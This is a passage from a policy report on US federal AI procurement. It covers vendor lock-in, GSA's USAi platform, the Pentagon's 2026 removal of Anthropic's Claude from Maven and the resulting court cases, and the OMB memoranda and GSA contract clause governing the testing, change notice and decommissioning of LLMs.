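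The AI agreements differ from that case in ways that favor the government. Three competitors made similar offers at the same time, so an agency could try several models before the prices rose. A chatbot that staff use in a web browser is also much easier to replace than security software installed on every computer. And GSA negotiates for the whole government, which makes it harder for a vendor to charge more to the agencies that most depend on its product. But GSA loses bargaining power as more employees rely on a product, because it cannot credibly threaten to let the agreement lapse.

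Google's offer looks the most like Microsoft's. It includes a 20 percent discount on Google's cloud services and builds on an earlier agreement that took 71 percent off Google Workspace, the company's office software. An agency that moved its documents, email and computing to Google along with its AI would find it much harder to change models later than one that bought only a chatbot.

The first renewals offer limited evidence of how dependent agencies have become. Wilkinson wrote that agencies were dealing with a dependence on promotional pricing. But OpenAI and Anthropic kept substantial discounts, which suggests they still felt some pressure from competitors or wanted to attract more users before raising prices. Better evidence would be how many agencies changed models when the dollar deals ended, and how much the rest now pay.

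An agency that can't switch vendors can end up with a worse product as well as a higher bill. A senior GSA official, speaking to GAO, compared today's AI companies to the search engines of the early 2000s and warned agencies against committing to the next AltaVista or Ask Jeeves, both of which lost out to Google.

### How far USAi makes switching easier

GSA also runs USAi, a platform that gives agencies access to models from several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It offers chat and help with administrative work. GSA wrote contract terms that set out who owns the data and limit vendors' access to what employees type. It chose to charge by use because it expected most employees to use the platform lightly. It also set lower prices for simple requests than for complex ones.

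GSA runs leading models through the same performance tests and tracks the results over time. Officials told GAO that they need these tests to judge whether a new version is worth its price. They also planned to run reliability tests before awarding any multiyear contract. VA, which bought its health record system without competition, never had a comparable way to test rival products.

For ordinary office work, USAi probably makes switching vendors very easy. An employee who uses one company's model to summarize reports can try another's without a new purchase or data agreement. The agency also gets test results for the alternatives without having to run every test itself. USAi does the most to reduce two obstacles to leaving a vendor, contract terms and the lack of a tested alternative.

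It does much less for custom work. Suppose an agency builds an AI agent that reads benefit applications, looks up records in three databases and drafts a decision. The agency has written the agent's instructions, connections and checks to suit one model. A different model may misread the same instructions or make different mistakes, so the agency would have to retest the whole system on its own cases, and GSA's general tests cannot replace that work. GSA officials said that high-impact uses, in which AI is a main basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety, require extra testing and continued monitoring.

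People and services can also tie an agency to a company. Officials who manage some of the most sophisticated tools in GAO's sample said the quality of a vendor's service affected results more than the quality of its model. An agency might replace the model in an afternoon but still need months to replace the engineers who adapted it to the agency's work. Most of the contracts GAO examined closely were for services, which suggests this kind of dependence could be common.

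USAi also has to attract enough users to make a difference. GSA began charging agencies for it around the start of September 2026, according to *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says* (Will, 2026). A few days later, OpenAI agreed to waive its own license fee. GSA now presents the platform as a way to spare agencies the work of buying and testing models, and it aims to pass on the OneGov discounts, according to *What do agencies get now that USAi isn't free?* (Bracken, 2026). But an agency that wants only ChatGPT may find it simpler to buy directly from OpenAI, especially if USAi costs more. It would then lose the easy comparison with other models, which is the platform's main protection against lock-in.

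Agencies can keep some of that protection without USAi. An agency could collect a few hundred real cases from its own work, with the correct answers, and regularly run them through the model it uses and at least one competitor's. The results would show how much accuracy the agency would lose by switching, and could also reveal whether a new version of its current model had introduced errors. The tests would cost money every year and might never lead to a change of vendor. They would still be worth paying for in any system the agency could not do without, because a model can become unavailable for reasons other than price, as the Pentagon's decision to remove Claude from Maven showed.

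## The Pentagon's removal of Claude from its systems

In March 2026 the Defense Department gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude, Anthropic's AI model, from all their systems. The removal, which took about seven months, is the best evidence so far of how hard it is to replace a frontier model that an agency relies on, because the military was using Claude on classified networks and in a war with Iran. The break was mainly over whether a company that supplies a model may prohibit some of the military's uses of it, not over price or performance.

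### How Claude reached Maven

US defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon cleared Anthropic for top secret work after 18 months of vetting, and from March 2025 it used Claude Gov, a version for national security agencies, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). StratNews Global reported that Claude was the first AI model approved to run on classified military networks.

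The military mostly used Claude through other companies' products. The best known is Maven Smart System, an intelligence analysis and targeting platform made by Palantir, the integrator. It is part of the same Maven effort whose early contracts lacked clear requirements. Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026) reported that Palantir's system used multiple prompts and workflows built with Claude. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* noted that the military used it in the Iran campaign.

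Anthropic's role ended once it delivered the model. The company could not see the military's prompts, alter a deployed model or shut it down. A deployed Claude model does not change on its own. To update it, the Pentagon has to replace it with a newly trained model, which cloud companies and the department test first.

The Pentagon therefore depended on Palantir for the system and on Anthropic for the model inside it. Palantir and other partners had also agreed to Anthropic's usage policy, so Anthropic's limits applied to the military through these contractors.

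This arrangement led to a dispute in January 2026, after US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. An Anthropic executive asked Palantir about the technology's role in the operation. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, wrote that the question raised concerns that Anthropic might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that the company did not object to that use. *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* (Albergotti, 2026) traced the conflict to this period.

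### Two prohibitions and "any lawful use"

Anthropic's policy for military users allowed uses such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform for its staff. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. On January 9, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services.

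Under such a term, a vendor cannot prohibit anything the law allows. The remaining limits come from the law and the department's own policies, which the department's lawyers are usually the first to interpret. If no law addresses a new use of AI, the contract allows it.

Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. Anthropic also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Amodei said the limits came from what Anthropic knew about how its models fail, and that the company had never objected to particular military operations. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

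The Pentagon held that military decisions belong to the government and that no supplier should be able to veto them. According to WFMD, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department did not want to conduct mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or to develop weapons that operate without human involvement. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception. The government's lawyer later warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines," according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The possibility of further restrictions makes it harder for commanders to know whether a tool they plan around will be available.

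Even if the Pentagon wanted neither of the prohibited uses, somebody would have to decide whether a borderline case falls under a prohibition. Suppose analysts ask a model to search commercial location data for one foreign agent, and the search also traces the movements of 50,000 Americans. The Pentagon might consider this lawful intelligence work, while Anthropic might consider it mass surveillance. If the contract contained the prohibition, the Pentagon would have to persuade Anthropic or risk a breach, whereas an "any lawful use" term would let it go ahead.

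Anthropic's argument about weapons is stronger than its argument about surveillance, because it depends on how well the model performs, which a developer is well placed to judge and the Pentagon could test. The surveillance argument depends mainly on gaps in the law, which a company is less specially placed to judge, although Congress has not closed them.

### From ultimatum to removal order

On February 24, Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities." He gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would either label the company a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it considers essential to national security. Anthropic pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, because they treated Claude as both a danger to national security and indispensable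 to it.

Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, shortly before the deadline, President Trump directed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave agencies that relied on it, such as the Pentagon, six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic.

Hegseth formally determined on March 3 that Claude was a supply chain risk, relying mainly on a four-page memorandum that Michael had written the day before. On the morning of March 4, Michael was still exchanging contract drafts with Amodei and wrote that they were "very close." The department's chief information officer issued the 180-day removal order on March 5, according to the district court, or March 6, according to the appeals court.

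Civilian agencies acted much faster than the Pentagon. GSA suspended Anthropic's models on USAi on February 27, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude the same day. VA suspended access on March 3. By the end of that week, Claude was no longer available at the Treasury. Blocking a chatbot takes an administrator a few minutes, but staff then have to find another way to do the work. The Department of Health and Human Services told employees to identify what depended on Claude and look for alternatives, which suggests it had no complete list of those uses when it cut off access.

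### Two courts and two laws

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two laws, and challenges to the two designations go to different courts. Section 3252 of the defense code is the narrower law, and a challenge to a designation under it can go to an ordinary district court. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers procurement across the government, and challenges under it go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, as the law firm Jones Walker explained.

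| | District court in California, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 | 2018 supply chain act |
| What counts as a risk | An adversary may sabotage or subvert a system | Any person may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| Free speech | The government retaliated against a critic | The Pentagon responded to a refused contract term |
| Notice | Anthropic should have had a chance to respond first | A chance to respond afterward was enough |
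| Result | Designation set aside | Exclusion of Claude upheld, 2–1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose any AI vendor, but found no legal basis for penalties that reached far beyond the Pentagon's own purchases. Section 3252 gives the defense secretary no power over other agencies' purchases or contractors' unrelated business.

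Lin also found little evidence of a security risk. Michael had warned in a memorandum that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but the government had largely abandoned that argument by the time she ruled. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, based partly on the company's statements to the press. Lin thought this distrust was hard to reconcile with the government's conduct, including its talks with Anthropic about using Mythos, a newer model, in sensitive work.

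The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the broader law. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, assumed that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the law's definition depends on what a supplier does, not on its motives, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic had argued that it had no back door or remote kill switch. The majority answered that Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions forever.

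The majority also accepted Hegseth's decision to remove Claude entirely, because a narrower remedy would have required the Pentagon to spend time and money examining every contractor's use of it. The majority considered any failure to notify Anthropic in advance harmless, because the company had later responded to the Pentagon's evidence and Hegseth had rejected its arguments in June.

Katsas based his free speech analysis on the order of events. Anthropic had advocated limits on AI for years, and the Pentagon had still given it a contract in 2025. The Pentagon acted only after Anthropic refused the contract term, he wrote in a passage reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

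Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the 2018 act as covering only deliberate, deceptive subversion, because it lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage." In her view, it was not meant for a contractor that openly enforces limits the government dislikes. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the defense secretary's demands or risk the same label.

Her warning matters for safety. Every developer of a frontier model shapes its behavior through training, so the majority's reading could cover any of them. A company that finds its model unreliable for a military task is normally expected to prohibit that task or at least warn the buyer. If a prohibition can lead to a national security designation, companies have a reason to keep their doubts out of the contract.

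The two decisions are compatible on the meaning of the laws, since the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. But the courts drew opposite conclusions about free speech from much the same events. Lin considered the risk that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use, while the D.C. Circuit considered what the company might train into the next one. Lin noted that the Pentagon tests each new model before using it and had not explained why that testing was insufficient. Such tests can miss behavior that appears only in rare conditions, so the majority's concern is reasonable, but it applies equally to models from OpenAI, Google and xAI.

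In practice, the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its systems, but the government could not enforce the wider boycott. In late October, GSA announced new discounts on Claude for other agencies.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The petition was still pending in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse expected the court to grant it, because the full court had reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Even a win for Anthropic would probably come too late to affect the removal, because the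 court refused in April to suspend the designation while it considered the case.

### How long the switch took

Early estimates of how long it would take to replace Claude varied widely. Before the designation, sources told Defense One (2026) that the military might need three months or longer to get an equally powerful tool on its classified networks. In Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, said that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

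| Date in 2026 | Days after the March 6 order | Reported status |
|---|---|---|
| June 8 | 94 | The Pentagon is testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI |
| August 31 | 178 | ChatGPT and Grok join Gemini on GenAI.mil |
| September 2 | 180 | Deadline |
| September 10 | 188 | Michael says about 90 percent of the move is complete |
| October 5 | 213 | The BBC reports that the Pentagon has stopped using Claude |

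The Pentagon missed its deadline by about a month. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean summary of the BBC's report, put the delay at about two months and attributed it to the number of systems that contained Claude.

Michael told reporters on September 10 that all the work on Maven and with Palantir had moved off Claude "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*), so by his account Maven did not cause the delay. He did not say what his 90 percent figure measured. If it was a share of systems, the remaining tenth may have included some of the hardest to move.

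About a week after the BBC's report, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude without any operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Sankar was in a position to know, but Palantir had an obvious interest in making that claim.

Seven months is fast for a change to classified software during a war, and several conditions made it easier. The order came from the president and the defense secretary, so no office could easily refuse. Three competitors had capable models ready. The copies of Claude already in use kept working while the military prepared to replace them, because Anthropic could not turn them off. An agency that uses a model hosted on the vendor's servers could lose access overnight.

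### What had to be rebuilt and retested

Palantir had to replace Claude with another model and rebuild parts of Maven, a source told Reuters. Maven's prompts complicated the switch because they might not work as intended with a new model. Operators also had to reconfigure the data they fed into the models and reconsider how they shared data with intelligence agencies, which also used Claude widely. They then had to check that the new models worked as the military expected, according to Defense One.

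According to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, the Pentagon had to remove each connection to Claude separately, and each replacement had to pass security reviews before it could run on a classified system. Users also had to adjust. After months with Claude, they had learned which prompts worked and where it tended to fail, but that knowledge is much less useful with a different model. People new to a model may trust an answer that an experienced user would have checked.

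OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok replaced Claude in Maven. Michael said that users there liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok faster than both. These are the impressions of an official who had pushed for the change. Another official complained to Vincent about the Pentagon's AI tools, saying that 20 minutes with Claude at home could match four hours on government systems. But that official blamed the limits of GenAI.mil, which could not build agents or work inside an email inbox, so the complaint is not evidence that the new models are worse.

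Comparing accuracy would be more important. The Pentagon could give Claude and its replacements the same intelligence reports and count how often each missed a relevant fact or misidentified a target. It is unclear whether anyone did this. Without such a test, "no operational impact" may mean only that the system kept running. Readers get no warning when a model drops a detail from a summary, much as clinicians got no warning when VA's software lost their orders.

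It is also unclear whether Saunders's estimate was too pessimistic or the Pentagon shortened the usual certification. If it skipped some checks to finish sooner, the switch could cause errors later.

No official figure for the cost of replacing Claude has emerged. Saunders called it "substantial" and expected a loss of productivity. Palantir's Maven-related contracts with the Pentagon and other security agencies were potentially worth more than $1 billion, but that figure measures the business at stake and is little guide to the cost of changing one component. A useful figure would include Palantir's engineering work, the security reviews and the time staff spent rewriting prompts and learning the new models. The Pentagon could then compare that total with the cost of keeping a second model ready in advance.

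### Dependence on the model, the integrator and the terms

The removal suggests that the Pentagon depended on the Claude model, but only temporarily. Michael said that relying on a single model was a mistake regardless of the dispute, because the leading model changes so often. The Pentagon now uses several models, which should make the next replacement quicker if it regularly tests the alternatives on the same tasks and keeps prompts that work with each.

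The Pentagon's dependence on Palantir probably grew. In March, a few weeks after the break with Anthropic, the Pentagon decided to make Maven a "program of record," which makes it easier to adopt across the military, according to Semafor's *Pentagon reportedly adopts Palantir as main AI system* (2026). The Marine Corps expanded its Maven licenses on October 1, according to Vincent's *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (2026). An integrator can make models easier to replace, because users can keep the same screens and data when the model changes. But each new user and connected data source makes the integrator itself harder to replace. Changing the model leaves Maven in place, so the experience of removing Claude offers little guidance on how the Pentagon would leave Palantir.

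Depending on a vendor's terms of use is a separate problem, because those terms can rule out a task even when the model works perfectly. A second model helps only if its maker accepts different terms. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised the concerns it had, and OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break between Anthropic and the Pentagon. In a memo to his staff, Amodei dismissed the OpenAI agreement's reported "safety layer" as "safety theater."

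"Any lawful use" terms solve this problem for the buyer, and GSA has pursued a similar aim with a contract clause that puts the government's terms ahead of the vendor's. But Anthropic's prohibitions had also kept Claude away from tasks that Anthropic considered unsafe. A buyer that removes such limits becomes responsible for finding out where the model fails. For autonomous weapons, testers would need to try the model under realistic battlefield conditions and have the power to withhold it if it performed badly. The Pentagon's testers had no such power over its health record system, which the department kept installing despite their advice.

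## What the procurement rules of 2025 and 2026 change

Since April 2025, OMB has issued three memoranda on how agencies should use, buy and test AI. GSA has turned some of those instructions into a contract clause for large language models (LLMs), the type of AI behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The clause matters because vendors must follow their contracts, while the memoranda bind only agencies. Together, the rules give agencies clearer rights to test AI and learn about changes to it. They do much less about outages and the cost of leaving a vendor, and they do not cover much of the military's AI.

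### OMB's three memoranda

OMB issued M-25-21 and M-25-22 on the same day in April 2025. M-25-21 covers how agencies use AI, and its strictest rules apply to high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a main basis for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety. A model that recommends whether to grant a disability claim would probably count, even if an employee signs every decision, but one that summarizes meeting notes would not.

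Agencies must follow seven minimum practices for high-impact AI. Before using a system, they must test it under realistic conditions and assess its likely effects. Once it is in use, they must monitor it, train its operators and make sure people can step in when it goes wrong. They must also give people a way to appeal decisions and consider feedback from users and the public. If a vendor keeps details of its model secret, the agency must still test the system, which it can do by sending it queries and studying the answers.

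Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to adopt these practices or stop using the system. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system after finding in writing that following it would increase overall risk to rights or safety, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must track waivers and report them to OMB. M-25-21 also allows limited pilots to run without all seven practices.

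The exception for critical operations is broad, and the official who applies it works for the agency that wants the system. HealthCare.gov opened under a similar arrangement, in which the head of CMS accepted the security risk and postponed the remaining tests. But a waiver leaves a written reason that OMB can question.

M-25-22, which covers buying AI, has applied to new solicitations and renewals of older contracts since about the start of October 2025. Besides the vendor lock-in terms OMB told agencies to seek, contracts must settle who owns the data and the work built on it, and must bar vendors from training commercial models on an agency's nonpublic data without its explicit consent.

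The memorandum also calls for continued testing, where possible on data the vendor cannot see. A vendor that has an agency's 300 test cases can adjust its product until it passes all of them, and the agency then learns little from the score about how the product will handle new cases.

The December 2025 memo M-26-04 carries out President Trump's executive order on "woke AI." Under its two principles, the LLMs that agencies buy should be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty, and they should be politically neutral. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. They must ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, guidance for users, a way to report bad outputs, and model or system cards, in which developers describe a model's tests and limits.

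Those documents could help with safety as well as bias, because they often list known weaknesses. An agency can test for truthfulness fairly easily, for example by checking whether a model gives the correct deadline for an appeal. Neutrality is harder to test because people disagree about which answers to political questions are neutral.

### What agencies have done so far

There is little evidence on compliance. GAO's study of 13 AI purchases cannot show whether new contracts contain the terms OMB wants, because all 44 agreements GAO read were signed before April 2025.

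M-25-21 also requires most agencies to publish an annual inventory of their AI uses, but GAO's study and the removal of Claude showed that some have trouble keeping track of their AI. An agency cannot test or monitor a high-impact system that its chief AI officer does not know about.

GSA's clause follows M-25-22, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions*, but it took effect about a year after the memorandum began to apply to new solicitations. Until then, contracting officers had to find or write their own terms for data, testing and vendor lock-in.

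None of this shows whether agencies follow the seven practices. To judge that, outsiders would need to know how many high-impact systems each agency had in April 2026, and how many of those had passed their tests, received a waiver or gone out of use.

### Which purchases GSA's clause reaches

The clause, 552.239-7001, is a class deviation, which is an authorized departure from an agency's standing acquisition rules that doesn't have to wait for formal rulemaking. GSA added it to a policy memo in late September 2026. Contracting officers could use it immediately and had to use it from October 19, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). It will remain in force until GSA rescinds it or, after another round of public comment, replaces it with a formal rule.

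GSA's AI contract clause applies when the government buys a product in which an LLM is a material feature and the model receives or produces government data, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. This includes chatbots, AI agents and office software with built-in AI. The clause does not apply to AI that a contractor uses only in its own internal systems, unless the contracting officer decides otherwise.

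GSA also planned to add the clause to its Federal Supply Schedules, the catalogs from which other agencies order, in a November 6 update. This could matter more than any single term, because agencies that order from existing contracts have to accept the terms already in them. If the contract FEMA used for its disaster planning tool had contained GSA's clause, FEMA would have had a right to test the tool from the start.

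Older agreements are less certain to have these protections. In *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*, GSA's senior procurement executive (Koses, 2026) let contracting officers decide whether to add new rules to existing contracts "with appropriate consideration," which usually means the government has to offer the vendor something in return. GSA announced its latest agreement with OpenAI in September, before the clause took effect, so the clause may apply to that agreement only if GSA added it.

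The clause applies only to LLMs, so it leaves out much of the AI that agencies use. Of the 13 purchases GAO reviewed, the clause would probably not cover those that analyze images or signals, such as FEMA's damage assessment software, the face comparison at airport security or VA's seizure detection. These tools also make errors that a right to test is meant to expose.

The chatbot that came with GSA's building maintenance software is a borderline case. Staff might enter government data into it, but a vendor could argue that an unrequested extra is not a material feature. A contracting officer who learned of the chatbot before signing could settle the question by adding a sentence to the contract.

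### What contractors must do

The clause overrides any conflicting vendor terms, including online agreements that users accept with a click. For example, it bars contractors from training models on government data, even if an employee clicks "I agree" on an AI tool's standard terms that let the vendor use customers' documents to improve its models.

It also covers what GSA calls government usage context, which means records of how the government uses a model, if they could reveal its nonpublic activities. A sudden rise in questions about one foreign port could hint at a coming operation, even to someone who never saw the questions.

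A contractor that commits a material violation of the clause must tell the contracting officer within 72 hours. It has seven calendar days to report a material change that makes the model less accurate or truthful, increases bias or weakens its safety guardrails. According to *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), the report must describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it and the harm found.

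The seven days begin when the contractor identifies the harmful change, which may be long after it made the change. If the contractor never notices the problem, it doesn't have to report it. Suppose a contractor updates a model on March 1, and the new version starts to misread dates in benefit applications. The contractor notices on March 20 and reports the problem on March 27, which complies with the rule. By then, an agency that handles 400 applications a day would have put more than 10,000 through the faulty version.

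Before replacing or retiring a model, the contractor must use "reasonable efforts" to let the agency try the successor alongside the old version. The trial should last at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. The agency could then run both versions on the same cases and compare their mistakes. But a contractor that makes a reasonable effort and still can't provide access has probably met its obligation.

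Companies that build on another firm's model have weaker duties because they don't control when that firm retires it. They must pass on the retirement notice within five business days and make their best efforts to provide the successor once it becomes available. Zava gives a current example. On September 30, 2026, Anthropic told developers that it would retire a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30, 61 days later. An integrator covered by the clause could have waited until October 7 to tell its customers, leaving them 54 days. That is enough for a 30-day trial only if the integrator has the new version working in its product by early November.

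Agencies can run automated tests on the system exactly as the vendor has configured it for their staff, and the contractor must use its best efforts to provide the tools. A general test of the same model could miss a fault in the agency's setup, such as an instruction that makes the model ignore attachments.

For AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps with software tools, the contractor must supply a summary of the steps the system recorded, the sources it retrieved and the models to which it routed requests. GSA acknowledges in the clause that the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning." For example, it might show that an agent sent a referral to the wrong clinic, but not why. The duty covers only what the system records, and a contractor whose product cannot produce the summary can promise to develop that feature and provide a stopgap.

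When the contract ends, the contractor must permanently delete government data and custom work, including backups and fine-tuned models, unless the agency tells it otherwise in writing. It must document the deletion. If the government ends the contract because the contractor broke its terms, the contractor may have to pay part of the cost of removing the system, up to 25 percent of the affected order's value.

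### What changed after March, and who objected

GSA published the first draft of the clause on March 6, 2026, a week after President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) directed contracting officers to put the clause in every solicitation and contract for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities." According to *AI for GSA Contractors*, by the law firm Jenner, the clause covered both the AI that contractors sold and the AI they used in their own work on a contract, and it banned foreign AI.

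The March draft would also have given the government a license to use AI for "any lawful Government purpose," much like the term Anthropic had refused to accept from the Pentagon. GSA narrowed the license in June after strong objections from industry, according to the law firm Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The June draft also required the government to give contractors written notice and a chance to fix problems before terminating a contract for cause.

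The June draft replaced the ban on foreign AI with a test of foreign control and let contracting officers set a percentage cap on decommissioning costs, according to PilieroMazza, another law firm. The final version included more changes.

| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of AI | Any | LLMs that process government data | LLM products the government buys that handle its data |
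| Foreign AI | Banned | Test of foreign control | Test of foreign control, with exceptions for some open models and components |
| Cap on decommissioning costs | None | A percentage set by the contracting officer | 25% of the affected order |
| Political neutrality | Efforts to follow the "Unbiased AI Principles" | Principles kept | Mostly replaced by reasonable efforts to be accurate and objective |

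The clause's scope was a common complaint. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) pointed out that the June draft left terms such as "processed by" and "incidental" undefined. If a federal official emailed a contractor whose email program used an LLM to suggest replies, it was unclear whether the contractor would have to apply the whole clause to its email. GSA largely solved this by excluding contractors' internal tools.

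Companies also disputed how far the duties should extend down the supply chain. The Professional Services Council, which represents government contractors, called the requirements unworkable for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run (PSC 2026). Such a developer may not know that a contractor is using its model, and may have no contract with that contractor. Companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to the draft over issues including the possible exclusion of open-source AI (Will 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

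Nvidia argued that the duties should "follow the data," and GSA mostly agreed. The final clause applies to subcontractors only if they handle government data. GSA also dropped the foreign-control requirements for models whose code, weights and training data are all public, but kept them for models that publish only their weights. That distinction has some logic, because outsiders can inspect a fully open model's training data for signs of tampering, though few agencies are likely to have the staff to do so.

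Other critics thought GSA should not write its own terms at all. At a listening session in July, some argued that the clause overrides standard commercial licenses and may conflict with a federal law that favors buying commercial products on commercial terms, according to the law-firm blog Alston Privacy. They also thought it ran counter to the government's effort to strip the FAR, the rulebook for most federal contracts, of rules that no statute requires. But that effort allows rules based on executive orders, and Koses's memo lets GSA add language that an executive order or OMB memorandum requires, which weakens the second argument.

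The commercial argument deserves more weight. If special terms drive away smaller vendors, agencies will have fewer alternatives to the companies they already use, and the clause could worsen the lock-in that OMB wants to prevent. But VA's experience with Oracle shows the harm of accepting a product without adequate terms on testing and incidents.

GSA gave up some useful protection as it revised the clause. The March draft required notice before material changes to an AI system, according to JD Supra's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI*. The seven-day rule for harmful changes allows notice afterward. But the final clause lets the government suspend a model at any time and for as long as it wants, while the June draft allowed suspension only until the vendor fixed the problem.

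Some critics were relieved by the final version but still worried about how it would work in practice, as Will (2026) reported in *‘Hallelujah’*.

### Would the rules have caught the lost orders?

The unknown queue, where VA's health record system lost clinicians' orders without warning, is a good test of the rules, even though it did not involve AI. If an AI agent had misplaced the orders in the same way, the seven-day notice would not have helped, because the fault was there from the first day and there was no harmful change to report. VA would have needed a contract that required Cerner to disclose known faults before the launch. The system cards that agencies must request under M-26-04 come closest to such a requirement, but they describe a model in general and may omit problems in one hospital's setup.

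The right to test the deployed system would have been more useful. Whether an order went missing in Spokane depended on which clinics Cerner had linked to the software, so a test on a demonstration copy might have found nothing. But testers would also have had to check that each order reached the clinic. The military's tests mainly scored whether users could complete their tasks, and they did not identify the queue that held the missing orders.

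VA planned an operational test and then dropped it, so a lack of permission was not its main problem either. GSA's clause allows agencies to test but does not require it. M-25-21 requires tests for high-impact AI unless the chief AI officer grants a waiver. For a system that routes medical orders, that requirement would probably have helped more than any term in GSA's clause.

Records of an agent's steps would have helped once somebody became suspicious. If 20 patients had called about scans nobody had scheduled, staff could have looked up where the agent had sent each order. They could also have compared signed orders with completed appointments every night and investigated the gaps. Without a regular check like this, the records would go unread until someone suspected a problem.

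Testing before launch cannot replace such checks, because rare faults are easy to miss. If a model makes a serious mistake in one case in 200, a random test of 300 cases has about a 78 percent chance of including at least one. For a mistake in one case in 1,000, the chance is 26 percent. An agency handling 400 cases a day would see the rarer mistake about every two and a half days.

### Outages and bargaining power

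GSA's clause would not have fixed the weak incident terms in VA's 2018 contract, because its 72-hour deadline applies only to violations of the clause. A contractor may not have violated it if a model is unavailable for ten hours, or is so slow that staff give up. An agency still needs its own targets for uptime and speed, a deadline for explaining outages, and penalties for missing them. Such penalties seem to have improved Oracle's handling of trouble tickets.

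The right to suspend a model gives agencies some more bargaining power. Under the new agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, agencies pay for what they use, so an agency that suspends a model stops paying for it almost immediately. VA could not pressure Oracle this way, because the hospitals that had switched to its software needed it around the clock. An agency that relied on one model to process benefits claims day and night would be in a similar position, even if its contract let it suspend the model.

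### The cost of leaving

The rules reduce some obstacles to changing vendors. Under M-25-22, an agency should be able to take its data with it, and under GSA's clause, the old vendor must then delete its copies. An agency that allows deletion too early could lose work it still needs, so it should export everything and check that the new system can read it before the old contract ends.

Custom work is harder to move. An agency might pay a vendor to fine-tune a model, which means training it further on the agency's own examples. If the vendor owns the underlying model, the fine-tuned version generally cannot run anywhere else. The agency could still use the examples to train a competitor's model. Prompts are also easy to copy, but they may not work as well with another model.

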